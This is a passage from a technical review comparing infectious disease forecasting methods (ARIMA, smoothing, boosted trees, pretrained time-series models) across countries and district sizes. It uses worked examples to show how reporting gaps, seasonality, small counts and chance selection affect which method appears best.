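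TimeGPT is an older model than Chronos-2, and Mills and colleagues tested only one horizon. Longer horizons may suit pretrained models better. Wang and colleagues forecast weekly cases of hand, foot and mouth disease, a childhood infection, in South Korea, in Singapore and at a hospital in Chongqing, China. One week ahead, ARIMA was about as accurate as the larger of two TimesFM versions. Five weeks ahead, the larger version's MAE was about 20% lower than ARIMA's in South Korea and Chongqing and the same in Singapore. Ten weeks ahead, it was less accurate than ARIMA in South Korea and slightly less accurate in Chongqing. The ARIMA models had no seasonal terms, which put them at a disadvantage with a seasonal disease.

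*Chronos-2* (2026), the paper on the model itself, compares it with the combined forecast of a European hub where research teams submit predictions for respiratory illness. Here too, the model did better at longer horizons, especially for acute respiratory infections, and was competitive at short ones.

Neither the Peruvian study nor the one by Wang and colleagues included exponential smoothing. Ebrahim and colleagues did, but on 7,200 artificial series from nine known processes. TimesFM-3's error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method in every scenario, while each classical method's error was at least 2.2 times the best in at least one scenario. The largest failures came with only two years of monthly data, when the software switched to non-seasonal models.

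With four or more years of data from a seasonal ARIMA process, automatic ARIMA was 21–24% more accurate than TimesFM-3. On series with many zeros, TimesFM-3 was no better than simple benchmarks calculated from the history. On this evidence, pretrained models are most useful to districts whose records are too short for a seasonal model.

### Different leaders in China and the United States

*EpiGuard* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared six pretrained models on forecasts up to four weeks ahead. EpiGuard is an automated outbreak-warning system that tries more than 30 models on each series and uses the one that did best over the latest four weeks. The table gives the MASE of each pretrained model and of the full system.

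| Model | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Toto 2.0 | 1.34 | 0.94 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.41 | 0.98 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 1.50 | 0.99 |
| Time-MoE | 1.52 | 1.08 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 1.62 | 0.92 |
| Sundial | 1.71 | 1.06 |
| EpiGuard, choosing for each series | 1.38 | 0.90 |

Moirai was best in the United States and fifth in China, and Wei and colleagues conclude that no single pretrained model is best everywhere. The evidence for this is thin because the two datasets differ in what they measure as well as in country. The Chinese data are five series of the share of tests positive for respiratory infections, the US data are case counts for ten notifiable diseases, and neither includes a comparison between districts.

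The table also supports using one model everywhere. Toto 2.0 was first in China and second in the United States, 0.02 behind Moirai. Choosing a model for each series gave a slightly lower MASE than Toto in the United States and a slightly higher one in China. EpiGuard's pool includes ARIMA and exponential smoothing, but Wei and colleagues publish separate scores only for the pretrained models.

Combining pretrained models may work better than choosing one. Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, compared 17 neural models' forecasts of influenza-like illness and hospital admissions in the ten US health regions, one to four weeks ahead. Their own network, which merges several pretrained forecasters, was the most accurate. Pretraining helped most with forecasts three and four weeks ahead, especially when the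 training data came from a related illness. Methods built on language models did worse than those designed for numbers.

Unlike most of the studies so far, this study used each series as it stood on the forecast date, before later corrections. But it tested no ARIMA model, and it had about 1,000 weekly observations per region, far more than most districts have.

### Boosted trees across several countries

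Before pretrained models were widely available, boosted trees had the best record in comparisons across several countries. *A Comparison of Infectious Disease Forecasting Methods across Locations, Diseases, and Time* (Dixon, Keshavamurthy and colleagues, 2022) covers typhoid, Q fever (which people catch mainly from livestock) and campylobacteriosis (a bacterial gut infection). It trained models on regional data from seven countries for 2009 to 2017, then forecast January to August 2018 in Australia, Israel and the United States.

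A version of XGBoost had the lowest average error for all three diseases on all three measures. It had 46 kinds of input, including climate, population and sanitation. The only statistical model in the comparison, an autoregressive model for counts called GLARMA, could handle far fewer. The ranking was less stable where cases were rare. For typhoid in Australia, XGBoost was best by MAE and GLARMA by RMSE. For typhoid six to eight months ahead, the best model was a simple neural network that was the worst overall. Dixon and colleagues found that the error measures disagreed more often as case numbers fell, and that the differences between models were then too small to matter in practice.

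Several of the same researchers later ran a larger test. Keshavamurthy, Pazdernik and colleagues (2025), in *Meeting Global Health Needs via Infectious Disease Forecasting*, compared nine models on six diseases that people catch from animals, in 213 regions of eight countries. They forecast one month ahead for 2017 and 2018. No model was best for every disease. LightGBM had the lowest MAE for brucellosis, a random forest for campylobacteriosis, an LSTM for Q fever, Prophet for tick-borne encephalitis and ARIMA for tularaemia.

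Some of these wins mean very little. For tularaemia, eight of the nine models had an MAE of 0.6 cases and the ninth had 0.7. For brucellosis, six models tied at 0.8. The differences were larger for campylobacteriosis, where the random forest's MAE was 40 cases and ARIMA's was 238. Keshavamurthy and colleagues attribute ARIMA's poor average to a few extreme forecasts, which a simple limit on forecast values might have caught.

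They describe the tree methods as consistently better than the rest, but their tables only partly support this. Across all the diseases, the random forest had the lowest MAE of any single model, 19.0, but Prophet's was 20.6, between those of XGBoost and LightGBM. For tick-borne encephalitis, Prophet and both ARIMA-type models beat all three tree methods. The trees had a clearer advantage over the neural networks in how often their 95% ranges contained the observed counts. LightGBM's ranges contained 94% of them, while those of the three neural networks contained about 8%.

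Keshavamurthy and colleagues also report an MAE of 8.7 for what they call an ensemble, less than half that of the random forest. For each disease and place, this ensemble takes the model that did best on the same 2017 and 2018 data used to score it, rather than averaging forecasts. Choosing the models after seeing the results lowers the MAE, as it did in Sri Lanka.

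## How missing reports, seasonality and small counts change which method wins

SARIMA was the most accurate of ten methods one month ahead in Bangladesh but ranked seventh of nine in Vietnam. Part of that difference comes from how researchers set up the tests, and part from the data. Methods react differently to missing reports, early peaks, very low case counts and unprecedented outbreaks, and districts differ in how often these occur.

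### When half the clinics do not report

Suppose a district has 100 malaria cases every month. One month, half of its clinics send no report, so the ministry records 50 cases. Reporting then returns to normal. The table shows what five methods forecast afterwards if the ministry treats the 50 as a real count. The two ARIMA-type models each have a coefficient of 0.5.

| Method | Next month | Month after that | Same month a year later | Sum of errors | Sum of squared errors |
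|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk (naive) | 50 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Smoothing, weight 0.3 | 85 | 89.5 | 100 | 50 | 441 |
| Seasonal-naive | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| ARIMA(1,1,0) | 25 | 125 | 100 | 100 | 6,250 |
| SARIMA(1,0,0)(0,1,0) | 75 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 3,750 |

The first three methods tie on MAE because their errors each total 50 cases. Smoothing clearly has the lowest RMSE because its error is spread over many small misses. ARIMA(1,1,0) extends the false fall and then the false recovery, which doubles its total error. The SARIMA model misses in the next month and in two months a year later, when it forecasts 50 and then 125.

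The ranking changes if the clinics have closed for good and the recorded count stays at 50. The random walk is right from the second month. Smoothing still forecasts 62 after four low months, and the seasonal-naive forecast is wrong for a year. A forecast of 50 would match the records, although the district would still have 100 cases.

Wrong counts also distort the training of machine-learning methods. In a table with twelve past counts per row, one wrong count appears once as the value to predict and twelve times as an input, so it affects 13 of the 84 rows that eight years of monthly data provide. If such dips are common, a random forest can learn that a sudden halving usually reverses, but a plain ARIMA model can't learn this for falls alone because it applies the same coefficient to rises and falls.

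Underreporting affects the choice of method only when the share of cases reported changes. If the same half of the clinics never reports, every count and every forecast halves, and the ranking of methods stays the same. Evans, Ihantamalala and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing the resolution of malaria early warning systems*, estimate that Ifanadiana, a rural district in Madagascar, had 377,211 symptomatic malaria cases from 2017 to 2020, while clinic registers showed 107,739. Registers were missing for only 2.2% of village-months, so most of the shortfall came from people who never reached a clinic.

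### False zeros, late forms and changes in testing

Recording a missing report as zero is a more severe version of the same error, and taking logarithms of the counts, as many studies do, makes it worse. After one false zero, exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.3 on the latest count lowers its forecast from 100 to 70. If the same method is applied to the logarithm of the count plus one, the forecast drops to 24.

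Multiplicative Holt-Winters can also carry the error into the next year. If a false zero cuts July's seasonal factor from 1 to 0.5 and the estimated level is 100, the method forecasts 50 for the next July. When the true count of 100 arrives, the method divides it by 0.5 and gets a level of 200. With a weight of 0.3 on that value, the estimated level rises from 100 to 130, and the forecasts for the following months are too high.

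Late reports make only the latest counts too low, but this happens every month. If the latest count is always 25% short, a random walk forecast is 25% too low, a smoothing forecast with a weight of 0.3 is 7.5% too low, and a seasonal-naive forecast is unaffected. Thai forecasters discarded the incomplete months, but ministries can instead divide the latest count by the share of reports that has arrived.

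New clinics and wider testing permanently shift the level of reported cases. In one commune of Ifanadiana, a pilot in which health workers actively looked for patients raised malaria treatment rates by nearly 40%. Evans and colleagues added an indicator for the months and villages with the pilot, to separate its effect from that of the weather. SARIMA models with outside predictors can also use such an indicator. Trees can use it only if the training data include months both with and without the change. Simple smoothing cannot use it and adapts slowly. If wider testing raises counts from 100 to 140, smoothing with a weight of 0.3 takes six months to come within five cases of the new level.

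### Marking gaps as gaps

All methods do better if the ministry marks a month as missing instead of recording a zero. Standard ARIMA software then uses the model's own forecast in place of the missing count and widens the uncertainty range until new data arrive. Exponential smoothing can do the same by leaving the level unchanged for that month, but many programs require an unbroken series, so an analyst must fill the gap first. Prophet and other regressions on the calendar leave the month out.

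XGBoost and LightGBM accept missing values and learn which branch to send them down. Neural networks usually need missing values filled in, preferably with an extra input that marks them as filled.

If some clinics reported, the analyst can scale the count up, as Yaari and colleagues did for districts in Mozambique. Madagascar's formula for ordering malaria drugs makes a similar correction for time:

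$$\text{order} = 4\times\frac{30\times\text{courses used in the last three months}}{90-\text{days closed or out of stock}} .$$

By this formula, a health centre that used 90 courses over 90 days but was closed for 30 of them needs 45 courses a month, not 30, and orders 180.

Outside data can also help a little with gaps. *Application and Validation of Geospatial Foundation Model Data* (2025) used XGBoost with satellite, population and mobile-phone data to predict 15 routine health indicators in 552 facility catchment areas of Malawi. The gains were modest, and predictions were poor for tuberculosis and malnutrition, which had few data to begin with. *Addressing challenges in routine health data reporting in Burkina Faso* (Rouamba, Samadoulougou and Kirakoya-Samadoulougou, 2020) instead modelled weekly malaria counts with a Bayesian method that draws on neighbouring places and months.

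Forecasts should not be scored against filled-in values. Sesay, Ngunyi and Imboga (2026), in *Probabilistic forecasting of monthly dengue cases using epidemiological and climate signals*, advise filling gaps in weather data using only the training period, and not filling missing case counts that a forecast will be scored on. The Sri Lankan study used a SARIMA model to fill such counts.

### How strong is the season?

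A standard measure of seasonal strength starts by splitting the series into a smooth trend, a seasonal pattern $S_t$ and a remainder $R_t$. It then compares the variance of the remainder with that of season and remainder together:

$$F_S = \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(S_t+R_t)}\right).$$

If the remainder has a variance of 400 and the season plus remainder has a variance of 2,500, the seasonal strength is 1 − 400/2,500 = 0.84. A value near 1 means the same pattern returns every year, and a value near 0 means there is no regular season.

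Short records inflate the measure of seasonality because the average for each calendar month also fits noise. A series of pure noise scores about 0.31 with three years of monthly data and 0.12 with eight. A ministry that uses seasonal models whenever the score exceeds some threshold would therefore use them too often in districts with short records.

Seasonal methods gain most where seasonality is strong and the horizon is longer than a month or two. Where there is no seasonal pattern, their extra terms only add error. In a flat, noisy series, the seasonal-naive forecast has a 41% higher RMSE than the long-run average, because its error combines the noise of two months. Sri Lanka had districts of both kinds. The seasonal part of Holt-Winters lowered its error in Anuradhapura and raised it in Badulla.

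### How many years a seasonal model needs

Monthly Holt-Winters has 16 values to estimate (three smoothing weights, a starting level, a starting trend and 11 free seasonal factors), so it needs at least 17 months of data. A SARIMA(0,1,1)(0,1,1) model loses 13 months to differencing and has two coefficients and an error variance to estimate, so it needs at least 16. These are the minimums for fitting the models, and forecasts from so few data would be very poor.

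The seasonal coefficient of a SARIMA model depends on pairs of changes one year apart. Three years of monthly data contain 11 such pairs, five years contain 35 and eight years contain 71. A correlation estimated from 11 pairs has a standard error of about 0.3, so true values of zero and 0.6 are hard to tell apart. With 35 pairs the standard error is about 0.17. Weekly reporting does not reduce the number of years needed, since four years of weekly data still contain only four Augusts.

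Sesay and colleagues required 48 months of data before their first forecast, to make the seasonal estimates more stable. In simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues, classical methods failed with two years of data. Four or five years is therefore a reasonable minimum for fitting a separate seasonal model to a district.

Models for districts with shorter records can use a simpler seasonal pattern or share one across districts. A sine and a cosine wave need two coefficients instead of 11, but they force the rise and the fall to have the same shape. Evans and colleagues estimated one seasonal cycle for each commune, shared by an average of 13 village areas.

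### Early peaks and epidemics every few years

A seasonal method can do worse than a flat forecast if the peak moves. In this invented example, the epidemic keeps its size and shape but comes a month earlier than last year.

| | May | June | July | August | September | Sum of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases this year | 60 | 200 | 60 | 20 | 20 | |
| Seasonal-naive forecast | 20 | 60 | 200 | 60 | 20 | 360 |
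| Flat forecast, last year's average | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 256 |

The seasonal-naive forecast makes two large errors, missing the June peak and predicting one in July. Prophet has the same weakness when it uses only a trend and the calendar, as in Bangladesh. SARIMA's short-term terms correct part of the error once cases start to rise, and so does a network that uses only the last three months.

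*Forecastability of infectious disease time series* (White and León, 2026) uses the frequencies in a series to score how regular it is, from 0% for pure noise to 100% for a single repeating wave. California's influenza admissions scored 41.6% in the 2017–18 season and 19.5% in 2021–22, after the pandemic had disrupted influenza's usual timing. The score describes a season that is already over, so a ministry cannot use it in advance to decide how much to trust a seasonal model.

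When epidemics come every few years, the method with the lowest MAE can be one that never forecasts an epidemic. Suppose a district has 300 dengue cases in July every third year and 30 in the other two. Forecasting the July average of 120 every year misses by 120 cases on average. The seasonal-naive forecast misses by 180, and forecasting 30 every year misses by 90.

Twelve years of data would contain only four such epidemics, which is very little for learning a cycle even if it were exact. Dengue's cycles are irregular because they depend partly on how many people are immune. Campbell and colleagues link the Vietnamese system's poor forecast of the June 2022 peak to missing information on long-term immunity, and suggest using case counts from several years earlier as a crude substitute. At short horizons, the latest counts already show whether it is an epidemic year, which favours methods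 that react quickly.

### The smallest possible error

Even a forecaster who knows a district's true average will usually miss the count, because cases occur partly by chance. If they occur independently at a steady rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean $\lambda$. Forecasting $\lambda$ then gives an average absolute error of about $\sqrt{2\lambda/\pi}$, or $0.8\sqrt\lambda$.

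| Average cases a month | Average error of a perfect forecast | As a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.56 | 39% |
| 40 | 5.0 | 13% |
| 400 | 16 | 4% |

Random variation in case counts makes good and bad methods hard to tell apart in small places. Suppose one method forecasts the true average every month and another forecasts 25% too high. In a ward that averages 4 cases a month, the second method forecasts 5, and its average error is 1.82 cases, only 17% more than the first method's. It would take about 56 months of forecasts for the expected gap between their errors to reach twice its standard error. In a district that averages 400 cases a month, the second method forecasts 500, and its error is about six times the first method's, a difference that shows within a month or two.

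Small counts also favour methods that react slowly. In a ward with a steady average of 4, the random walk has an RMSE of 2.8, smoothing with a weight of 0.3 has 2.2, and the long-run average has 2.0. In a large district, real changes are much bigger than the random noise, so reacting quickly helps more.

Real counts usually vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, because infections cluster. The negative binomial distribution allows for this extra variation with a variance of $\mu+\alpha\mu^2$, where $\mu$ is the mean. With $\alpha$ = 0.04, the standard deviation at a mean of 4 is 2.15, barely above the Poisson value of 2. At a mean of 400, it is 82 instead of 20. Large districts are therefore harder to forecast than the 4% in the table suggests.

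The floor on forecast error can also show when a reported error is implausibly small. In *Hybrid models combining trend and seasonality components with machine learning algorithms*, one hybrid had an MAE of 0.74 cases in North Goa in 2019. Even a perfect forecast could have an error that small only if the district averaged about one case a month or fewer. The study describes a malaria peak there that year, so the forecasts probably used information from the test months.

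White and León found the same narrowing between methods in US hospital admissions for influenza and COVID-19. More populous states had more regular series, and the forecasting hubs' ensembles beat a naive baseline by more where the series was more regular. For influenza, ten extra points on their regularity scale was associated with a weighted interval score about 0.10 lower relative to the baseline's. The link between population and regularity was much weaker in weekly than in daily data, and ministries rarely have daily data.

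### From Manila's region to its villages

Francisco, Carvajal and Watanabe (2024), in *Hybrid Machine Learning Approach to Zero-Inflated Data Improves Accuracy of Dengue Prediction*, ran six machine-learning methods on dengue data for Metropolitan Manila as a whole, its 17 cities and 437 villages. They trained the methods on data from 2009 to 2012 and tested them on data from 2013. The table shows how much of the variation in dengue rates the best and worst methods explained, adjusted for the number of predictors.

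| Data | Zeros in training data | Best method | Explained by best | Explained by worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region, weekly | under 1% | XGBoost | 88% | 79% |
| Region, monthly | none | Neural network | 72% | 49% |
| City, monthly | 2% | Conditional forest | 50% | 31% |
| City, weekly | 13% | Conditional forest | 45% | 36% |
| Village, monthly | 45% | Random forest | 26% | 17% |
| Village, weekly | 71% | Conditional forest | 12% | 4% |

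In weekly village data, four of the six methods had RMSEs between 0.161 and 0.165, so choosing among those four made almost no difference to accuracy. When Francisco and colleagues fitted a separate model to each village, 54% of the models explained less than 10% of the variation. The models did better in villages with larger populations and more frequent dengue.

The methods used weather and land use but no recent case counts, so they could not detect an outbreak already under way. Methods that use past counts might differ more clearly in accuracy, though the Poisson floor would limit them too.

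### Models made for counts and for many zeros

ARIMA and the additive forms of smoothing treat a count as a continuous number with bell-shaped errors. Near zero this gives ranges that include negative cases. Count models forecast a Poisson or negative binomial distribution instead, which cannot go below zero. One of them, INGARCH, makes this month's mean $\mu_t$ depend on last month's count and last month's mean. Sesay and colleagues used the form

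$$\log\mu_t = b_0 + b_1\sin\frac{2\pi m_t}{12} + b_2\cos\frac{2\pi m_t}{12} + b_3\log(1+y_{t-1}) + b_4\log(1+\mu_{t-1}),$$

where $m_t$ is the calendar month. The last two terms resemble exponential smoothing, which also mixes the latest count with the previous estimate.

One study compared an INGARCH model with an LSTM, a negative binomial regression and a mechanistic model on dengue in Freetown, Sierra Leone. The city averaged 20 cases a month from 2015 to 2024 and had none in 18% of months. INGARCH had the best average logarithmic score at one, two and three months ahead. In direct comparisons, it gave the observed counts a probability about 20–30% higher than the LSTM did. Its 90% prediction ranges contained 88–97% of the counts, while the regression's contained only 53–62%. The study covered only one city, had 32 forecasts per horizon in its main comparison, and did not test SARIMA,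 smoothing or naive forecasts.

Where most counts are zero, two further types of model help. A hurdle model first forecasts whether there will be any cases, then how many if there are some. *Spatial occurrence-intensity modeling of dengue incidence in southernmost provinces of Thailand* describes sub-district dengue in these two steps. A zero-inflated model allows for two kinds of zero, months in which cases could not appear in the record at all and months in which none happened to occur:

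$$P(y=0) = \pi + (1-\pi)e^{-\mu} .$$

Suppose a clinic fails to report in 40% of months, the missing reports are recorded as zeros, and the clinic sees an average of 4 cases in the other months. If cases in those other months follow a Poisson distribution, 41% of all months will show zero. A single Poisson model with the same average of 2.4 would predict only 9%. Evans and colleagues used a zero-inflated negative binomial model for their villages. *Socioeconomic and environmental factors associated with dengue fever incidence in Guatemala* considered one because 127 of 340 municipalities had no dengue in 2017 and 2018.

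Francisco and colleagues built a hurdle model out of machine-learning methods. The first step distinguished village-weeks with dengue from those without fairly well. Given a random one of each, it ranked the one with dengue higher 80% of the time. For the second step, they report that the conditional forest explained 72% of the variation, while none of the other five methods explained more than 16%. The random forest, a closely related method, explained 13% on a similar number of cases. Because the gap is so wide, the conditional forest's result needs to be replicated before a ministry relies on it.

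### Outbreaks larger than any in the past

Suppose a district with a steady 100 cases a month, and never more than 150, reports 200 and then 400.

| Method | Forecast for next month | Upper limit of later forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal-naive | 100 | last year's highest month |
| Random forest trained before the outbreak | at most 150 | 150 |
| Simple smoothing, weight 0.3 | 211 | 211 |
| Naive | 400 | 400 |
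| ARIMA(1,1,0), coefficient 0.5 | 500 | 600 |
| The same ARIMA on logarithms | 566 | 800 |

If cases double again to 800, every method forecasts too low, and ARIMA on logarithms comes closest. If the outbreak has peaked and cases fall to 200, ARIMA on logarithms misses by 366 cases and smoothing misses by 11. Methods that can extrapolate a rise also continue it past the peak, so they overshoot, as SARIMA did during Bangladesh's 2023 outbreak.

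Some neural networks also have a limit on how high they can forecast. An LSTM's outputs lie between −1 and 1, so a forecast that is a weighted sum of them has a maximum fixed in training. Dividing each series by its recent average lets that maximum rise with the series.

Count regressions can err in the opposite direction. If the logarithm of the mean depends on last month's raw count with a coefficient of 0.01, a rise from 100 to 400 cases multiplies the forecast by 20. If it depends on the logarithm of that count with a coefficient of 0.7, the same rise multiplies the forecast by 2.6. The Freetown regression used raw counts and INGARCH used logarithms, which may explain part of the gap between them.

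Falling counts also make extrapolation difficult. All three machine-learning methods forecast too many malaria cases for North Goa in 2018, with MAEs of 18 to 31 against 11 for SARIMA. For India's national counts, *Time series analysis of malaria cases* chose ARIMA(1,2,2), whose forecasts follow a straight line. The model continued the steep fall of 2017 to 2022 and implied no locally acquired cases by 2027–2028. This forecast holds only if nothing interrupts the decline, and the model can go on to forecast negative counts.

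### Local or state-level forecasts

Forecasting for a larger area reduces noise, but it hides local differences in timing. In *Local Influenza Forecasts Outperform State-Level Forecasts in the United States*, Kim, Pasco and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in 173 groups of counties, each with more than 250,000 people. They forecast the share of emergency visits due to influenza, once from local data and once by applying the state's forecast to the local area. Both forecasts came from boosted trees trained on all places together.

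| Weeks ahead | Areas where the local forecast had the better WIS | Average cut in WIS | Areas where it had the better MAE | Observations inside 95% range, local | Observations inside 95% range, state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8% | 39.2% | 96.0% | 91% | 59% |
| 2 | 90.8% | 19.6% | 76.3% | 83% | 61% |
| 3 | 78.6% | 11.4% | 61.3% | 78% | 61% |
| 4 | 69.4% | 6.5% | 53.2% | 72% | 58% |

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with both ARIMA and a flat baseline. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from starting at the right local level, which any method can do if it has local data. They did not test adjusting the state's forecast to recent local counts, which they acknowledge officials might do instead. Four weeks ahead, the local forecast had the lower MAE in barely more than half of the areas. For each influenza season, they trained the model on the other two, including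 later ones, so accuracy could be lower in real use.

Local epidemics often differed from the state's. Some peaked more than five weeks earlier or later, and some peaks were higher or lower by a factor of up to 2.8. The gains were largest in urban areas that make up a small share of their state's population. Kim and colleagues left out places with fewer than 250,000 people because their data were noisier, but many districts and nearly all wards are smaller than that.

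### Villages and clinics

The Madagascar system covers much smaller places, 195 areas of about 1,000 people each. It forecasts malaria up to three months ahead from rainfall, bed-net campaigns and satellite measures of standing water, vegetation and temperature. When Evans and colleagues left out one year at a time, the median error was 16 cases per 1,000 people a month, against 36 for a model that gave every village the district average. That baseline is weak because it doesn't account for seasons or differences between villages. The case numbers being forecast were also estimates, made by correcting register counts for people who live far from a clinic.

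Evans and colleagues also tested the forecasts on drug orders at 15 health centres. The ministry's formula relies on the last three months, so it orders too little when malaria rises from October to January. Its orders fell short of what the centres needed 33.8% of the time, compared with 14.2% for orders calculated from the forecasts. The median error was 113 treatment courses for the forecast-based orders and 286 for the formula, but this comparison is hard to interpret because both methods order four months' stock and the test compares it with two months' need. Even a perfect forecast would have ordered twice what was needed, with a median error of about 138. The model also had an advantage because its training data covered the same four years as the test.

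No published study appears to compare ARIMA, exponential smoothing and machine learning on ward or clinic counts. The Manila study is the closest for villages, but it includes only machine-learning methods. Zinszer, Kigozi and colleagues used facility data from Uganda to find out which predictors matter in different settings (*Forecasting malaria in a highly endemic country using environmental and clinical predictors*, 2015).

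*Predicting malaria epidemics in Burkina Faso with machine learning* (Harvey and Valkenburg, 2021) forecasts weekly malaria cases at a primary health facility 13 weeks ahead. It combines a random forest with Gaussian processes, which fit smooth curves and give a range around them. At the most sensitive alert level, the system caught more than 99% of epidemics, but only 30% of its alerts were right. At the strictest level, more than 99% of its alerts were right, but it caught only 5% of epidemics.

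## How often a district's best method is best by chance

In Sri Lanka, Thailand, Vietnam and Bangladesh, the method with the lowest error differed from district to district. Briët and colleagues and Kiang and colleagues took this as a reason to choose methods locally. But even if the methods were equally good, chance would produce different winners in different districts, so the variation alone is weak evidence of real local differences. The evidence would be stronger if each district's winner won there again on later data. The US influenza forecasting programme, which scores many models in every state and season, comes closest to testing this. Its leading model usually changed from season to season, while an ensemble of all the models stayed near the top.

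### Two equal methods in 25 districts

Suppose two methods are equally good in each of 25 districts, no district has a tie, and the districts are independent. The winner in each district is then a coin toss. Each method wins 12.5 districts on average, and about 96% of the time neither wins more than 17. The chance that one method wins all 25 is

$$2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^{25} \approx 0.00000006,$$

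or about 6 in 100 million. A study of 25 districts is therefore almost certain to find that no method was best everywhere, even if the choice makes no difference.

A study is likely to find that no method is best in every district even when one method really is. If that method has a 90% chance of coming out best in any given district, it has only a 7% chance of coming out best in all 25.

The best method varies more between districts when more candidates are compared. In Sri Lanka, 21 of 90 ARIMA-type forms were each best in at least one of the 25 districts. Picking a form at random for each district would give about 22 different forms on average, so the winners were about as varied as random picks, although the 90 forms were not all equally good.

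A lopsided count is better evidence of a real difference, because if two methods are equal, one of them wins 18 or more of the 25 districts only about 4% of the time. But such a result favours using the winning method everywhere. An even split could come from two equal methods or from two methods that are each truly better in half the districts, and counting wins cannot distinguish these cases.

### Districts that share an epidemic

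Real districts are not independent. Neighbours share a rainy season and often an outbreak, and a method that handles that outbreak well tends to win in all of them. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the results of any two districts. The standard deviation of the number of wins among $n$ districts is then

$$\frac{\sqrt n}{2}\sqrt{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

If two methods are equally good, the number of districts each one wins has a standard deviation of 2.5 across 25 independent districts. If the results have a correlation of 0.2 between districts, the standard deviation is 6.0, and a split of 18 to 7 is less than one standard deviation from even. In the extreme case of five independent regions whose districts always agree, the chance that one of the two methods wins all 25 districts rises to 1 in 16.

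Correlation between districts can also make a chance result look like a regional pattern. If one method wins throughout the north and another throughout the south, the cause may be a lasting difference between the regions or a single outbreak that happened to suit one method. In *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, exponential smoothing and a random walk did well around the influenza peak, when their flat forecasts were an advantage, while a cubic regression that tends to continue exponential growth was at its worst. If the test months cover an epidemic peak in one region and a steady rise in another, different methods may win even though the two regions' epidemics follow the same course.

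### Why the winner's score is too good

A method's test error reflects both its skill and its luck in the test months. Picking the method with the lowest error favours lucky methods, and their luck does not carry over to later months.

Suppose every method has a true average error of 20 cases a month in a district, and monthly errors have a standard deviation of 15. The average over 24 independent months then has a standard error of about 3. The table shows the average error that the method that scores best would appear to have. The third column accounts for the methods' tendency to miss the same outbreaks.

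| Candidates | Winner's error in the test, unrelated errors | Winner's error in the test, errors correlated at 0.8 | Winner's error in later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.3 | 19.2 | 20 |
| 10 | 15.3 | 17.9 | 20 |
| 90 | 12.4 | 16.6 | 20 |

In this example, with ten candidate methods and correlated errors, using one method everywhere appears to give an error about 12% higher than using each district's winner, even though choosing a method for each district has no real benefit. The gaps in the country studies, also measured in hindsight, were smaller, about 7% in Vietnam and 9% in Bangladesh. Gaps of that size could be mostly luck, though the comparison is rough because the noise in the example is invented.

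On the data used to choose the methods, picking the best one for each district can never have a higher error than using a single method everywhere, because each district gets the method with the lowest error there. Scoring the chosen methods only on a later test period, as the long Sri Lankan series would have allowed, removes this advantage. Luck in the later period is unrelated to the choice, so the reported error is right on average. An analyst who changes the choice after seeing those scores has used the later period for selection too, so it no longer provides a fair test.

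### Three tests of a real local difference

If one method really suits a district better, it should win there again. To check this, the analyst picks each district's winner in two separate periods, ideally with different epidemics in each, and counts how many districts have the same winner both times. A method that is better everywhere also wins repeatedly, so this count should be compared with the number expected without local differences. Suppose Method A wins 20 of 25 districts in each period and Method B wins the other five. Even with no local differences, 17 districts would be expected to have the same winner both times. To detect local differences, the analyst should count how many of B's five districts are the same in both periods. Chance alone would give one on average, and three or more only about 4% of the time.

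A rule that predicts the best method from traits such as population or seasonal strength should also work in districts that the analyst did not use to find it. Holding out whole regions is better than holding out scattered districts, because neighbours share epidemics. This check matters because a search through ten irrelevant, independent traits has a 40% chance of finding at least one that looks significant at the 5% level. The link that Kiang and colleagues saw between province traits and accuracy has not been tested this way.

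A ministry most needs to know whether choosing a method for each district gives lower errors on later data than using the single best method everywhere, when both choices are made on the earlier data. Areed and colleagues ran a similar test in the Mekong Delta, where adjusting an ensemble's weights by district did not improve its forecasts.

Significance tests in each district, such as the Diebold-Mariano test, cannot replace these checks. If two methods were equally accurate in 25 independent districts, testing each district at the 5% level would still give a 72% chance of at least one significant difference.

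### Model rankings in the US forecast hubs

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has coordinated influenza forecasting since 2013 through a programme called FluSight. Teams from universities, companies and government submit forecasts every week before anyone knows the outcome, so no team can pick its model on the test data. Since the 2021–22 season, they have forecast hospital admissions with confirmed influenza, nationally and in each state. The usual score is the relative WIS, which compares a model's WIS with that of a baseline that repeats the latest count. A value below 1 means the model did better than the baseline.

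In *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts one to four weeks ahead in 50 states, Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico. Ten individual models qualified in both seasons, not counting FluSight's own baseline and ensemble.

| Model | Relative WIS, 2021–22 | Relative WIS, 2022–23 | Rank among the ten, 2021–22 | Rank among the ten, 2022–23 |
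|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-TimeSeries | 0.74 | 0.67 | 1 | 2 |
| PSI-DICE | 0.83 | 0.70 | 2 | 3 |
| UMass-trends_ensemble | 0.85 | 0.80 | 3 | 4 |
| SGroup-RandomForest | 0.91 | 0.82 | 4 | 6 |
| MOBS-GLEAM | 1.02 | 0.61 | 5 | 1 |
| GT-FluFNP | 1.03 | 0.81 | 6 (tie) | 5 |
| SigSci-TSENS | 1.03 | 1.00 | 6 (tie) | 8 |
| CU-ensemble | 1.08 | 0.83 | 8 | 7 |
| UVAFluX-Ensemble | 1.27 | 1.11 | 9 | 9 |
| SigSci-CREG | 1.97 | 1.33 | 10 | 10 |

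The correlation between the two sets of ranks is about 0.8, so models that did well in one season tended to do well in the other. The ranks separated good models from poor ones better than they identified the best model. MOBS-GLEAM, a mechanistic model, rose from fifth to first. FluSight's ensemble, which takes the median of the submitted forecasts, scored 0.82 and 0.77, and only CMU-TimeSeries beat it in both seasons.

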